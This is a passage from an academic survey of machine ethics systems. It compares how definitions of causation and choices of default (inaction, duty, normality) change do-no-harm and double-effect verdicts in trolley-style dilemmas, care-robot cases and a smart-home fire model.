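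Changing the soup alone does not save the guest, whether or not one holds the wine fixed. The guest survives only if both are changed, so under Halpern's definition the two poisonings together are a cause and each is only part of one. A do-no-harm principle that covers only complete causes permits each act, while one that also covers parts of causes forbids both. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his definition, which is a reason to include parts.

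Adding detail to a model can turn part of a cause into a complete cause. Suppose, following one of Halpern's examples, that the modeller adds three variables for what killed the guest: "soup alone", "wine alone" and "both". The first two are false in the actual case. If one holds those two at false and sets "soup" to false, "both" also becomes false and the guest lives. Poisoning the soup is now a cause by itself, and so is poisoning the wine.

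If the modeller adds only "wine alone" and writes dies := soup ∨ wine alone, poisoning the soup is still a cause, but poisoning the wine is no longer part of one. Halpern considers this desirable, because the variables show which details the modeller cares about. A do-no-harm principle's verdict on the wine therefore depends on which details the modeller recorded.

Quantities raise the same difficulty. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 120 kilograms are needed to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If 50 are enough, only the two together are a cause. If 80 are needed, A is a cause and B is not even part of a cause, although B would typically count as a contributing cause in law.

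A finer model gives the same result as the law. Suppose the pollutant comes in 20-kilogram barrels, five from A and three from B, and each barrel has its own variable. Any four barrels would kill the fish, so saving them means removing at least five of the eight. Every set of five barrels is therefore a cause, so each of B's barrels is part of a cause.

### A death that would have happened anyway

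In the rockfall case, setting "shoot" to false leaves "rockfall" true and the climber still dies, so the shot is not a but-for cause of his death. The subset-deletion test compares shooting him with doing nothing, and he is dead in both final states. The do-no-harm principle permits the shot under both tests.

This excuse can apply to any killing, because Lindner and colleagues evaluate only the final state of a plan, after the last exogenous event. Suppose the modeller includes an event at time 50 in which the victim dies of old age. He is then dead in the final state whatever the agent does, so the principle permits shooting him at time 0. To prevent this, the modeller has to attach the negative utility to a more specific fact, such as dying before time 50.

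The shot is forbidden under both the causal-path definition and the NESS test because the climber is alive before it and dead after it. What the rocks would have done is irrelevant.

Halpern's definition gives three different answers, depending on how the modeller represents the rockfall:

| Representation of the rockfall | Status of the shot |
|---|---|
| A background condition that interventions cannot change | Neither a cause nor part of one |
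| An ordinary variable | Part of a cause |
| An ordinary variable, plus "the rocks kill him" := rockfall ∧ ¬shoot | A cause |

In the last model, "the rocks kill him" is false in the actual case, because the climber is already dead when the rocks fall. If we hold that variable at false and set "shoot" to false, the climber lives.

### A backup killer

Unlike the rockfall, the second gunman acts only if the agent does not. If "shoot" becomes false, "backup" becomes true and the man still dies, so the shot is not a but-for cause. In a plan, the second gunman is an exogenous event that occurs if the victim is still alive, so skipping the shot does not save the victim. HERA and the subset-deletion test therefore both permit a robot to shoot someone if it believes that somebody else is ready to do so.

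The shot is forbidden under Halpern's definition without any extra variables. The second gunman did not actually fire, so we can hold "backup" at false. Setting "shoot" to false then gives dies := false ∨ false, and the man lives. The shot is also forbidden under the causal paths and the NESS test, for the same reason as in the rockfall case.

### A blocked rescue

The results reverse when the agent blocks a rescue by cutting the rope. Without the cut, the helper would rescue the swimmer, so the cut is a but-for cause of the drowning and therefore also a cause under Halpern's definition. The subset-deletion test forbids the plan because removing the cut from it would prevent the drowning.

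Under the 2015 rules of Berreby and colleagues, cutting the rope prevents the rescue, but no causal path leads from the cut to the drowning. The swimmer drowns because he is in the water, and the agent did not put him there. To link the cut to the drowning, the system would need a rule that the rescue would have prevented the drowning, but in this system only an event that occurs can prevent another.

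Under the 2018 rules, cutting the rope would exclude the helper's choice to throw it, but the exclusion does not extend to later events such as the drowning. Berreby and colleagues leave such chains unclassified because naming them requires a philosophical position. The helper has not omitted to throw the rope either, because an omission requires that the action was possible. The system therefore still finds that neither the person who cut the rope nor the helper caused the drowning.

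The NESS test does not count the cut as a cause for a similar reason, since the facts that trigger the drowning concern the swimmer and the water. In either event-based system, the modeller can make the cut a cause by adding "the rope is cut" to the conditions for drowning, but must first work out that the rope mattered.

Now suppose that no helper was on the bank, so the cut made no difference. The equation becomes

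drowns := cut ∨ no helper.

This has the same form as the equation for the two poisons, and both terms on the right are true in each case. Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must treat the cases alike. Under Halpern's definition, cutting the rope is part of a cause, just as poisoning the soup is. If the do-no-harm principle counts parts of causes in order to forbid poisoning the soup, it also forbids cutting a rope that nobody was going to use.

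Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations" and adds assumptions about what normally happens. The imagined situation that reveals a cause must then be at least as normal as the actual one. A dinner without poison easily meets this requirement, but a helper suddenly appearing on an empty riverbank may not. If it doesn't, cutting the rope is no longer part of a cause.

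Subset deletion distinguishes the two cases without assumptions about normality, because both poisonings are steps in the cook's plan and the helper's absence is not a step in any plan.

### Results

The table gives the verdicts of a do-no-harm principle under each definition. The first row assumes that HERA judges each poisoning separately.

| Case | But-for test | Subset deletion | Causal paths (2015) | NESS test | Halpern's definition |
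|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two poisons | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if parts of causes count |
| Rockfall | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on the variables |
| Backup killer | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Blocked rescue | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

Under the causal-path definition and the NESS test, blocking the rescue is permissible only if the modeller has not listed the cut rope as a condition for drowning.

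Only Halpern's definition can forbid all four acts without such help, but it needs the extra variable for the rockfall and a principle that counts parts of causes. Its disagreement with the NESS test over the two poisons comes from the modified version of the definition. In the 2008 paper, Halpern formulated his own version of the NESS test and gave conditions under which it is equivalent to the earlier Halpern-Pearl definition. All the examples he and Pearl had considered met those conditions.

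### The boat again

The boat dilemma has the same structure as the backup killer. In HERA's model, the boat sinks if the crew does not throw the biggest person overboard, and that person dies either way. The sinking boat takes the place of the second gunman:

| | Toss | Boat sinks | Big person dies | Three others die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | True | False | True | False |
| But-for test: set "toss" to false | False | True | True | True |
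| Halpern's definition: also hold "boat sinks" at false | False | False | False | False |

In the second row, the big person still dies, so the toss is not a but-for cause of his death. In the third row, he lives, so the toss is a cause under Halpern's definition. HERA's do-no-harm principle, which permits both options under the but-for definition, would then forbid throwing him overboard. Because refraining does not appear in any of the equations, the principle would still permit keeping everyone aboard, in which case all four people die.

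Subset deletion gives the same verdict as the but-for test. The causal paths and the NESS test give the same verdict as Halpern's definition, because the toss puts the person in the water where he drowns.

Double effect permits the toss under either definition. The big person's death does not appear in any other variable's equation, so it cannot be a means to the rescue, whichever variables one holds fixed. The toss therefore meets condition 4 without the but-for defence that Lindner and colleagues give.

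The sum in condition 5 depends on the definition of causation. It is 3 if the toss causes only the rescue and 2 if it also causes the death, so it is positive either way.

The verdict changes if the boat holds only two people and will sink with both of them unless one throws the other overboard. The but-for test counts only the survivor, so the total is 1 and double effect permits the toss. Halpern's definition also counts the death, so the total is −1 + 1 = 0, and double effect forbids the toss because the total is not greater than 0. The but-for test arguably gives the better answer, since both people would drown without the toss.

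Halpern's assumptions about normality could reverse the boat verdict again. Showing that the toss is a cause requires imagining an overloaded boat that stays afloat with everyone aboard. Halpern rejects a similar scenario, in which a train fails to take the left track although the railway switch is set to the left, because he considers it less normal than what actually happened. If the floating boat is also less normal than what actually happened, the toss is not a cause, and the do-no-harm principle permits it.

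The backup killer case may be different. Here we have to imagine the second gunman not firing. If "normal" means what people ought to do, not firing is more normal than murder, and the agent's shot is still a cause. If it means what this gunman would typically do, the shot is not a cause, for the same reason as the toss. The modeller would have to choose a meaning of "normal" as well as the variables.

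### Were finer definitions needed?

Lindner and colleagues were right that they did not need Halpern's finer definitions to reach their published verdicts. The utilitarian and Pareto principles do not use causation, and the principle of double effect gives the same results in the switch, boat and lie cases under either definition.

But they also list a do-no-harm principle among HERA's principles, and its verdict on their own boat case depends on which definition of causation is used. They mention in a footnote that the finer definitions allow several literals together to be a cause, as the case of the two poisons requires. A year later, Lindner and colleagues found in the workshop paper on plans that removing one effect at a time was not enough, and they began testing combinations.

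Sarmiento and colleagues argue that systems cannot ignore such cases, because overdetermination is common in real life. They give the causes of pollution, suicide and economic loss as examples.

A better reason for using the but-for test, at least in large models, is that it takes less computation. A program makes one intervention and solves the equations once. Under Halpern's definition, the program may have to try every set of variables to hold fixed. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete.

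His proof turns a logical formula into a causal model. Every variable in the formula copies a switch X₀, which is off, and the outcome Y is on exactly when X₀ is on and the formula is true. Turning X₀ on turns on every variable except those held off, so choosing which variables to hold off is the same as choosing truth values for the formula. For "p or q, but not both", holding p off while q turns on makes the formula true, so Y turns on. X₀ being off is a cause of Y being off exactly when some choice of truth values makes the formula true, and deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

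If the cause may contain several variables, the program must also check that no smaller subset of them qualifies as a cause, which makes the problem DP-complete. The problem falls into higher complexity classes under the two earlier versions of the definition. By comparison, the subset-deletion test is co-NP-complete.

None of this matters for models as small as HERA's. To test whether the toss causes the big person's death, a program can hold fixed any combination of three other variables ("refrain", "boat sinks" and "three others die"). That gives 2³ = 8 combinations, and each requires solving at most three short equations. Thirty other variables would give more than a billion combinations, although a program could skip variables that have no influence on the outcome.

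## How the systems decide what counts as doing nothing

The poisonings, the shootings and the cut rope are all actions. Harm can also result from inaction, and the verdict then depends on the default with which the system compares the agent's conduct. A do-no-harm principle can forbid inaction only if the default is something else, because inaction makes no difference compared with itself. The modeller sets the default, often just by choosing how to represent doing nothing.

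### Refraining in HERA

HERA's switch model has a variable for refraining, but the five deaths depend only on whether the bystander throws the switch ("five die := ¬throw"). If the bystander refrains, changing "refrain" to false leaves "throw" false, so the five still die and refraining is not a but-for cause of their deaths. Lindner and colleagues intend this result, writing that refraining "never directly causes harm, while it might let harm happen". The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore comes from the modeller's decision to leave "refrain" out of the equations.

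The modeller could instead drop that variable and identify refraining with "¬throw". HERA's definition of a cause permits this because a cause can be any literal. Setting "¬throw" to false means throwing the switch, which saves the five and kills the one. Not throwing is therefore a but-for cause of five deaths and one survival. The do-no-harm principle forbids not throwing and still forbids throwing, so the bystander has no permitted option. Double effect also forbids not throwing, because the utilities add up to −5 + 1 = −4.

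A third encoding keeps "refrain" as a separate variable but changes the equation for the five deaths to "five die := refrain". The outcomes are the same as before, but double effect now forbids throwing the switch as well. Setting "throw" to false does not make "refrain" true, so the five would live even without the throw. HERA therefore does not count their survival as an effect of throwing, which leaves only the one death in the sum.

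The table gives the verdicts for all three encodings, with the double-effect sums in brackets. The sums include survivals as well as deaths.

| Encoding | Throw: do no harm | Throw: double effect | Refrain: do no harm | Refrain: double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate variable, five die := ¬throw | Forbidden | Permitted (4) | Permitted | Not applicable |
| Refraining is "¬throw" | Forbidden | Permitted (4) | Forbidden | Forbidden (−4) |
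| Separate variable, five die := refrain | Forbidden | Forbidden (−1) | Forbidden | Forbidden (−5) |

Lindner and colleagues point out that "¬throw" does not identify refraining when there are more than two options. Suppose the bystander could also sound a horn that clears both tracks. If he sounds the horn, he does not throw the switch, but he has not refrained from acting. This is a good reason to give refraining a separate variable, but it does not show that refraining causes nothing. If the bystander stands still, the five die because he neither throws the switch nor sounds the horn, and each of these omissions is a but-for cause of their deaths.

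Treating refraining as the negation of the action also changes the do-no-harm verdicts on the other two dilemmas. Not throwing the big person overboard causes the boat to sink and the three others to die, so the principle forbids it. The principle still permits throwing the big person overboard, because that person would die anyway, so the crew's only permitted option is the one that saves the other three. It forbids both of the care robot's options, because lying causes a false belief and not lying causes Mr Smith's poor health.

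Even with a separate variable, the modeller has to decide which behaviour to call refraining. A bystander might already be holding down a spring-loaded lever that keeps the trolley on the side track, where it will kill one person. If he lets go, the trolley will kill five people instead. If the model treats holding on as the action and letting go as refraining, the do-no-harm principle forbids him to hold on and permits him to let go. If the model treats letting go as the action, both verdicts reverse.

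### The initial state as the default

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, use the state of the world at the moment the agent receives an order. They designed their rules for planners that control robots and "softbots", which are programs that do jobs such as managing files. A user protects a condition C with the constraint dont-disturb(C):

If C holds in the initial state, C must also hold after every action in the plan.

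A user might tell a softbot to reduce disk use below 90% but forbid it to delete files that have no backup on tape. Before adding a deletion to its plan, the planner checks the deletion's effects against the constraint. If the deletion would violate it, the planner can back up the file first or look for another plan. If no safe plan exists, it should refuse the order.

A weaker constraint, restore(C), applies only to the final state, and the user's goal overrides it when the two conflict. For example, a softbot may uncompress old mail files to search them, but must compress them again afterwards.

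Neither constraint requires the agent to improve on the initial state. If everyone can already read a private file, the agent need not protect it. Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because the agent can satisfy them all by leaving everything as it is. Unlike the subset-deletion test for plans, checking an action is also quick, because the planner only has to compare the action's effects with the constraints.

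Weld and Etzioni assume that only the agent causes change, so doing nothing always preserves the initial state. A moving trolley violates this assumption. Suppose a constraint protects the lives of all six people in the switch case. Everyone is alive at the start and someone is dead at the end whatever the bystander does, so the formal definition forbids both options. Weld and Etzioni also state the constraint informally: none of the agent's actions may make C false. This version permits both options, because the bystander only moves a lever and it is the trolley that kills. They list weakening the assumption of a static world among the most important open problems.

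They also consider how to cover inaction. They call an agent vigilant if it prevents people from harming themselves. A computer does this in a basic way when it asks whether the user really wants to delete all files. A constraint could name the people it applies to, either one person, such as Sam, or everyone, so that the agent would prevent their violations as well as its own.

Weld and Etzioni raise three problems with this proposal. The agent does not know what other people are trying to achieve, so it might undo their work or tidy up before they have finished. Weld and Etzioni also expect users to find the agent extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete information might also spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent instead of doing useful work.

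### Empty actions, inertia and where the model starts

Lindner and colleagues' extension of HERA to plans uses the empty action as the default and lets exogenous events continue while the agent does nothing, so it avoids Weld and Etzioni's difficulty with the moving trolley. Their Asimovian principle, however, has no fixed default, because it compares the plan with every available alternative.

Inertia has a similar role in the event calculus, because a system that looks for the event behind each change can attribute nothing to an agent who stands still. Sarmiento and colleagues write that a model of the trolley problem has to represent the fact that inaction would cause five deaths. But in their 2022 language, every event is either an agent's action or exogenous, and inaction is neither. If the bystander stands still, the search for the causes of the crash ends at the initial positions of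 the trolley and the switch.

The model's start time can therefore affect who counts as a cause. Suppose the bystander turned the switch towards the five at noon and is standing idle five minutes later. If the model starts before noon, his act is a cause of the deaths under the NESS test. If it starts at one minute past noon, the switch's position is an initial fact, and nothing he does afterwards causes the deaths. Weld and Etzioni's rules have the same weakness. A robot that spilled oil while carrying out yesterday's order does not have to clean it up when carrying out today's, because the oil is part of the new initial state.

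Modellers also have to decide which facts persist by inertia. For example, a robot might be holding up a patient who cannot stand. If "the patient is supported" persists, the robot can drop him only through an action, such as opening its grip, which a do-no-harm principle can forbid. If the support lapses unless the robot renews it at each time step, the robot drops him by doing nothing, and the principle permits this.

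### Omissions as events

The 2018 system of Berreby and colleagues instead represents omissions as events. Each omission corresponds to a particular action that was possible, so a bystander who could have thrown the switch, shouted or phoned for help commits three omissions by standing still.

An omission leaves the state of the world unchanged, but when tracing causes, it is treated as having the opposite effects to the action. Throwing the switch would make it point to the side track, so not throwing it causes it to keep pointing to the main track. The usual causal rules then link this to the five deaths. A do-no-harm principle that covers omissions as well as actions therefore forbids both options, as it does in HERA when refraining is represented as "¬throw".

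However, the 2018 system treats omitting any newly possible action as the default when it compares courses of events. An omission can therefore count as a cause of harm in the actual course of events but as part of the neutral background in an imagined one.

*ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (Bourgne, Sarmiento and Ganascia, 2021) describes its action model as able to model omissions precisely. A year later, Sarmiento and colleagues published a definition of causation that uses a language with no omission events.

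### Normality, default actions and default utilities

Research on causation and harm offers three other ways to set a default. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock built on Halpern's earlier proposal about normality by ranking the imagined situations that can reveal a cause by how normal they are. Normality can depend on statistics, on moral and legal rules, or on how something is supposed to function. Suppose a neighbour promises to water the houseplants but doesn't, and they die. His omission is a cause of their death because it is normal to imagine him watering them. A stranger's omission is not, since it is less normal to imagine her letting herself in to water them.

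Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action with a default action. They start from a common philosophical definition, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They then replace "without it" with a specific alternative, ā. The harm caused by action a is

h(a, x, y) = Σ over y* of P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)).

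x stands for the circumstances, y for the actual outcome, y* for a possible outcome under the default, and U for the person's utility. The formula gives the average amount by which she would have been better off under the default, counting outcomes where she would have been worse off as zero.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments therefore have a recovery rate of 80%. If no treatment is the default, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, because half of the patients that treatment 2 kills would have survived without it.

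The same formula gives a different view of withholding treatment if the default changes:

| Default | Harm of giving treatment 1 | Benefit of giving treatment 1 | Harm of giving no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The 0.3 refers to the same 30 patients in every 100, those who live with treatment 1 and die without it. A doctor who gives them nothing has failed to benefit them under the first default and has harmed them under the second. Richens and colleagues suggest choosing the default to suit the question, for example a placebo to measure the harm of a medicine and standard clinical practice to judge a negligent decision.

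Another of their examples shows that "leaving things alone" can be ambiguous. Alice has invested $80 in the stock market, and her return is normally distributed with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can change the investment, cancel it and return her $80, or leave it as it is. Leaving it is the default, so it causes no harm. If cancelling were the default, leaving it would have an expected harm of about $31, because the return might be less than $80.

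Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Halpern set a default for the outcome instead of the behaviour. Under their definition, an action harms someone only if it causes an outcome with a utility below the default and an alternative would have led to a better outcome. The default distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit her. A person who does not receive an expensive present is worse off than she could have been, but her utility is not below the default.

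None of the machine ethics systems described so far appears to have adopted any of these proposals. The empty action in Lindner and colleagues' plans is a special case of a default action, but the modeller cannot replace it with another default, such as an assigned task. Richens and colleagues apply their own measure to a model that selects drug doses using trial data. They report that the doses it finds are significantly less harmful than those found by the standard method, and no less effective. But that model weighs harm against benefit and does not apply a moral rule to decide what is permitted.

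### A care robot that does not give a drug

Suppose a hospital has assigned a care robot to give a patient a heart drug at eight o'clock. The patient feels well, but without the drug she will have a heart attack at nine. A cleaning robot in the same room could also give her the drug, but nobody has assigned it to do so. Neither robot acts, and she has the attack. The structural equation is

attack := ¬care robot gives ∧ ¬cleaning robot gives.

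The attack has a utility of −5, and staying well has a utility of +5. If either robot had given the drug, she would have stayed well, so each omission is a but-for cause of the attack. The table shows whether a do-no-harm principle would permit each robot to do nothing. The row for any available alternative uses the Asimovian principle.

| Default or encoding | Care robot | Cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
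| HERA, separate variable for refraining | Permitted | Permitted |
| HERA, refraining as "not giving" | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Initial state, formal definition | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Empty action | Permitted | Permitted |
| Any available alternative | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Inertia, without omission events | Permitted | Permitted |
| Omissions as events (2018) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
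| Normality, based on duties | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Default action: the robot's assigned task | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Default utility: staying well | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Only the normality ranking and the default action distinguish between the two robots, because they take the assignment into account. The default utility does not, because it concerns how well off the patient should be, not who should help her. All the existing systems treat the two robots alike.

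If the patient is already having the attack at eight and the drug would end it, only the verdicts based on the initial state change. Doing nothing leaves her no worse off than she was at the start, so Weld and Etzioni's definition permits it for both robots. A default based on the initial state can therefore require a robot to prevent an illness but not to cure one.

The 2018 omission rules have a loophole. Suppose the care robot locks the medicine cupboard at seven and cannot open it again. It then cannot give the drug at eight, so under the rules it does not omit to give it. As with the blocked rescue, the rules also do not link the loss of that option to the harm that follows. They therefore do not count the robot as a cause of the attack, although they would have if it had left the cupboard open and stood still.

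The choice of default matters even more if the treatment itself does a little harm. Suppose the robot has to inject the drug, which leaves a bruise with a utility of −1. HERA's do-no-harm principle forbids the injection and permits the robot to let the patient have a heart attack. If refraining is defined as "not giving", the principle forbids both options. By Richens and colleagues' measure, the injection does no harm under either default, because the measure is based on the patient's total utility, which is 5 − 1 = 4 with the injection and −5 without it.

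### Should inaction or duty be the default?

Making inaction the default ensures that a do-no-harm principle always permits at least one option. Without this default, the principle forbids both options in the switch case under several of the definitions above. The default also limits what morality can demand. A bystander is not responsible for every death he could have prevented, and a robot does not have to search constantly for people to rescue. The modeller also does not need to supply a list of duties.

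The care robot is a serious objection because it can fail at its only task, or switch itself off during its shift, and still satisfy the principle. Philosophers who distinguish doing harm from allowing it need not accept this result, since on some accounts people can do harm without moving, as when an actor spoils a performance by not turning up. The examples of the spring-loaded lever and the supported patient also show that it is not always clear which behaviour is inaction.

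A default based on duty or normality gives a better verdict on the two robots. It is also closer to how people judge negligence, usually by comparing what a professional did with what she should have done. But this default can excuse harmful duties. In Richens and colleagues' formula, the default action always has zero harm, because it is compared only with itself. If bloodletting were standard medical practice, a doctor who bled her patients to death would count as doing them no harm. Franz, the SS officer, could likewise defend torture as his assigned task.

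A ranking based on moral norms would avoid this, but a purely statistical one creates another problem. If the care robot has forgotten the drug every day for a month, the statistical ranking treats forgetting as normal. A scenario in which the robot gives the drug is then less normal than what happened, so its omission no longer counts as a cause of the attack.

Sarmiento and colleagues follow Wright in leaving questions of duty to other stages of the inquiry, so they would object to using either kind of default within the causal test. The same objection applies to how HERA encodes refraining, which builds a moral distinction into the choice of variables.

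A system could respect Wright's separation by treating omissions as possible causes and considering duties afterwards. Its harm principle would forbid every action that causes harm, but would forbid a harmful omission only if the agent had a duty to prevent that harm. This would forbid the care robot from doing nothing but allow the cleaning robot to do nothing. It would also forbid the bloodletting, regardless of standard practice, and allow an ordinary bystander to leave the switch alone. The deontic cognitive event calculus has an operator that could express such duties.

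This rule would still leave some agents without a permitted option. If the person at the switch is a signal operator whose job is to protect the five, throwing the switch causes a death and leaving it alone breaches a duty. The operator would need a way to weigh the duty against the harm, which a do-no-harm principle does not provide.

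## Which dilemmas the systems were tested on, and what the tests show

The builders of these systems tested them on a few dilemmas, mostly variants of the trolley problem, and wrote the formal models themselves. They rarely used cases like the poisoned dinner or the blocked rescue, where the definitions of causation give different results. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) uses HERA to model one of the few household cases, a smart home that has to decide what to do in a fire.

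| System | Test cases | Encoded by | Principles applied | Own data from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERA | Switch, boat, lie, cake or death, footbridge, hijacked aeroplane | Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel; Möllney | Utilitarian, double effect, Pareto, do no harm | Yes, but not to check these verdicts |
| HERA in a smart home | Fire, lights, games console | Dennis and colleagues | Utilitarian, Kantian | None |
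| HERA for plans | Switch, footbridge, Sokoban puzzles | Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel; Benninger | Six principles; only do no harm for Sokoban | Apparently none |
| ACE and its predecessors | Switch, footbridge, medical treatments, two factories, electric circuit | Berreby and colleagues; Sarmiento and colleagues | Double effect and others; none for the factories and the circuit | Apparently none |
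| Deontic cognitive event calculus | Switch, footbridge | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Double effect | None, but they cite an experiment |
| Counterfactual logic programs | Bombing and loop cases | Pereira and Saptawijaya | Double effect, triple effect | Apparently none |
| Rules for embedded ethics | Footbridge, drone | Bonnemains and colleagues | Double effect | Apparently none |

A test of such a system can check whether it returns the verdict philosophers expect, measure how much computation it needs, or compare its verdicts with what people think. Most published tests only check for the expected verdict.

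### Textbook verdicts and running times

If a program is supposed to apply double effect but permits the push in the footbridge dilemma, there is a mistake in the program or the model. But a correct verdict is weak evidence that the program works, because the person who writes the model already knows the answer and can adjust the equations, variables or utilities until the program returns it.

The cases are also too few to distinguish these systems from much cruder programs. A program with the single rule "never push anyone" gives the same verdicts as the doctrine of double effect in both the switch and footbridge cases.

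These two cases also don't help to choose between definitions of causation, because the but-for test, the NESS test and Halpern's definition all count the bystander's throw of the switch as a cause of the death on the side track. A builder needs cases of overdetermination or preemption to tell the definitions apart. Sarmiento and colleagues' two factories provide both, but they used them to test a definition of causation and did not apply a moral principle.

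In a stricter test, several people who did not know the expected verdict would each encode the same written story, and the builder would compare the results. None of the systems in the table appears to have been tested this way.

Benninger's tests on Sokoban puzzles and the proving times that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report measure how fast the programs run. They help to determine whether a robot could reach a verdict in time, but not whether the verdict would be correct.

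### A smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and colleagues built JUNO, an agent that contains HERA. JUNO repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings, updates its model, uses HERA to work out which actions are permissible, and performs one of them.

A context in JUNO consists of a condition, such as "night", and a set of changes to the model that apply while the condition is true. In one example, being able to see has a default value of 10 and using electricity has a value of −1, so turning on the lights in the dark has a total value of 9. At night, when people want to sleep, the context reduces the value of seeing to 0. Turning on the lights then has a total value of −1, so a utilitarian home leaves them off.

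At each step, JUNO returns to the default model and applies every context that currently holds. Dennis and colleagues require that contexts that can hold at the same time never assign different utilities to the same fact. Otherwise, the verdict could depend on the order of the updates.

A simpler model of the house shows how easily the utilities can go wrong. Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of slides, calls it "The Smart Home that would not evacuate". In HERA's notation, its equations are:

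- lights on := turn on lights
- people can see := lights on ∨ daylight
- people leave := evacuate ∧ people can see
- danger := fire
- people are safe := people leave ∨ ¬danger

Safety is worth 10, having the lights on and leaving the house are worth −1 each, and being able to see is worth 0 or 2, depending on the context. The next table applies HERA's five conditions for double effect, assuming that the home intends only the good effects.

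| Situation | Action | What it causes | Sum | Is something bad a means? | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire by day | Evacuate | People leave (−1) and are safe (+10) | 9 | Yes, leaving | Forbidden |
| Fire at night, lights off | Evacuate | Nothing | 0 | No | Forbidden |
| Fire at night, lights off | Turn on lights | Lights are on (−1), people can see (+2) | 1 | Yes, having the lights on | Forbidden |

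By day, people are safe only because they leave, and leaving is a nuisance with a utility of −1. Condition 4 therefore rules out saving everyone in the house. At night, nobody can see the way out, so trying to evacuate has no effect, and no good consequence justifies it. Turning on the lights would help, but the electricity is a bad means to being able to see.

The slides give a looser version of double effect, which requires only that the consequences have a positive balance and that the agent intend nothing bad. This version permits the evacuation by day if the home does not intend people to leave. It still forbids the attempt at night, because the balance is 0 and therefore not positive.

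Even more strangely, the do-no-harm principle forbids evacuating by day, because this causes people to leave, but permits evacuating in the dark, when nobody gets out.

In the 2021 model, leaving the house has a small negative utility by default, but this becomes 0 if there is a fire. With the same change in the simpler model, leaving is no longer a bad means, the daytime sum is 10, and the principle of double effect permits the evacuation.

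The change does not help at night. Each option in HERA contains exactly one action, so the home cannot turn on the lights and evacuate in the same option. A plan could include both actions in sequence, but the principle of double effect would still forbid it, because the lights would be a bad means to safety. The modeller would also have to set the cost of electricity to 0 during a fire.

### What the model checker proved

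Dennis and colleagues did not rely on trying out a few fires. They used a model checker, which examines every possible combination of contexts and every order in which the contexts can change. The home in their case study can turn on the lights, evacuate, or switch on a games console to keep noisy children quiet. They checked this property:

□(B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate))

Here □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", B means that the agent believes something, and D means that it has attempted an action. In words, whenever the home believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate.

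The proof succeeded for a utilitarian home and for one that uses HERA's Kantian principle, which forbids using anyone merely as a means. Dennis and colleagues do not report a proof for double effect or do no harm, the two principles that cause problems in the simpler model.

The two homes behave differently in other cases. If a parent wants to watch television and the children are noisy, the utilitarian home switches on the console. The Kantian home leaves it off, because switching it on would use the children for a goal that does not benefit them. It does switch on the console if the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, because in the model, wrapping benefits the children.

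The Kantian principle can only rule actions out. On an ordinary evening with quiet children, it permits both evacuating the house and turning on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore let the utilitarian part of HERA choose among the permitted actions. The proof about fires shows that the Kantian principle never blocks the evacuation, but the utilitarian part selects it.

The property also allows several failures. It concerns the home's belief, so a broken smoke detector does not violate it. "Eventually" sets no deadline. Since D covers only attempts, a home that ordered an evacuation in the dark would satisfy the property even if nobody could find the door.

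JUNO also guarantees that HERA has approved every action the agent performs, except that the agent does nothing by default if HERA permits no action. This default does not have to pass the moral test. Under the principle of double effect and with the simpler model, the home would therefore stay idle during a fire.

When a check fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of contexts in which the property does not hold. Residents who changed the utilities could use it to find which change had stopped the home from evacuating.

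### The experiment behind the trolley simulations

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord took their switch and footbridge cases from an experiment by Marc Hauser and colleagues (2007) and collected no judgments of their own. The experiment gave 19 trolley problems to a large number of participants. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, the participants' choices followed double effect regardless of their background, their ethical views or the order of the dilemmas.

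Hauser and colleagues describe four of the problems in detail, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated the first two. They acknowledge that in the third, the loop case, people judge it permissible to throw the switch even though double effect forbids it. The experiment therefore supports their formula in the two cases they simulated but counts against it in the loop case.

People and a program may reach the same verdict in different ways. *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2017) summarises a rival account by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who distinguish personal from impersonal dilemmas and attribute many moral judgments to emotion. If people reject the push because it involves physical contact, they reach the verdict that double effect implies without considering whether the death is a means.

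### Do people find some dilemmas harder than others?

Kuhnert and colleagues used HERA's models to predict how difficult people would find a decision. They modelled four dilemmas: the switch case, the boat, the hijacked aeroplane, and a pregnancy in which the treatment needed to save the triplets would kill the mother, who would otherwise survive.

The switch case and the pregnancy have the same equations. In both, acting kills someone who would otherwise have lived. The boat and the aeroplane also share their equations, and there the victims of the action would have died anyway. (This version of the aeroplane model does not mention refraining, so it avoids the fault in Möllney's.)

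In all four dilemmas, the utilitarian principle permits only acting. The Pareto principle also permits only acting in the boat and aeroplane dilemmas, but it permits either option in the switch and pregnancy dilemmas. Kuhnert and colleagues expected people to find a decision harder when the two principles give different verdicts.

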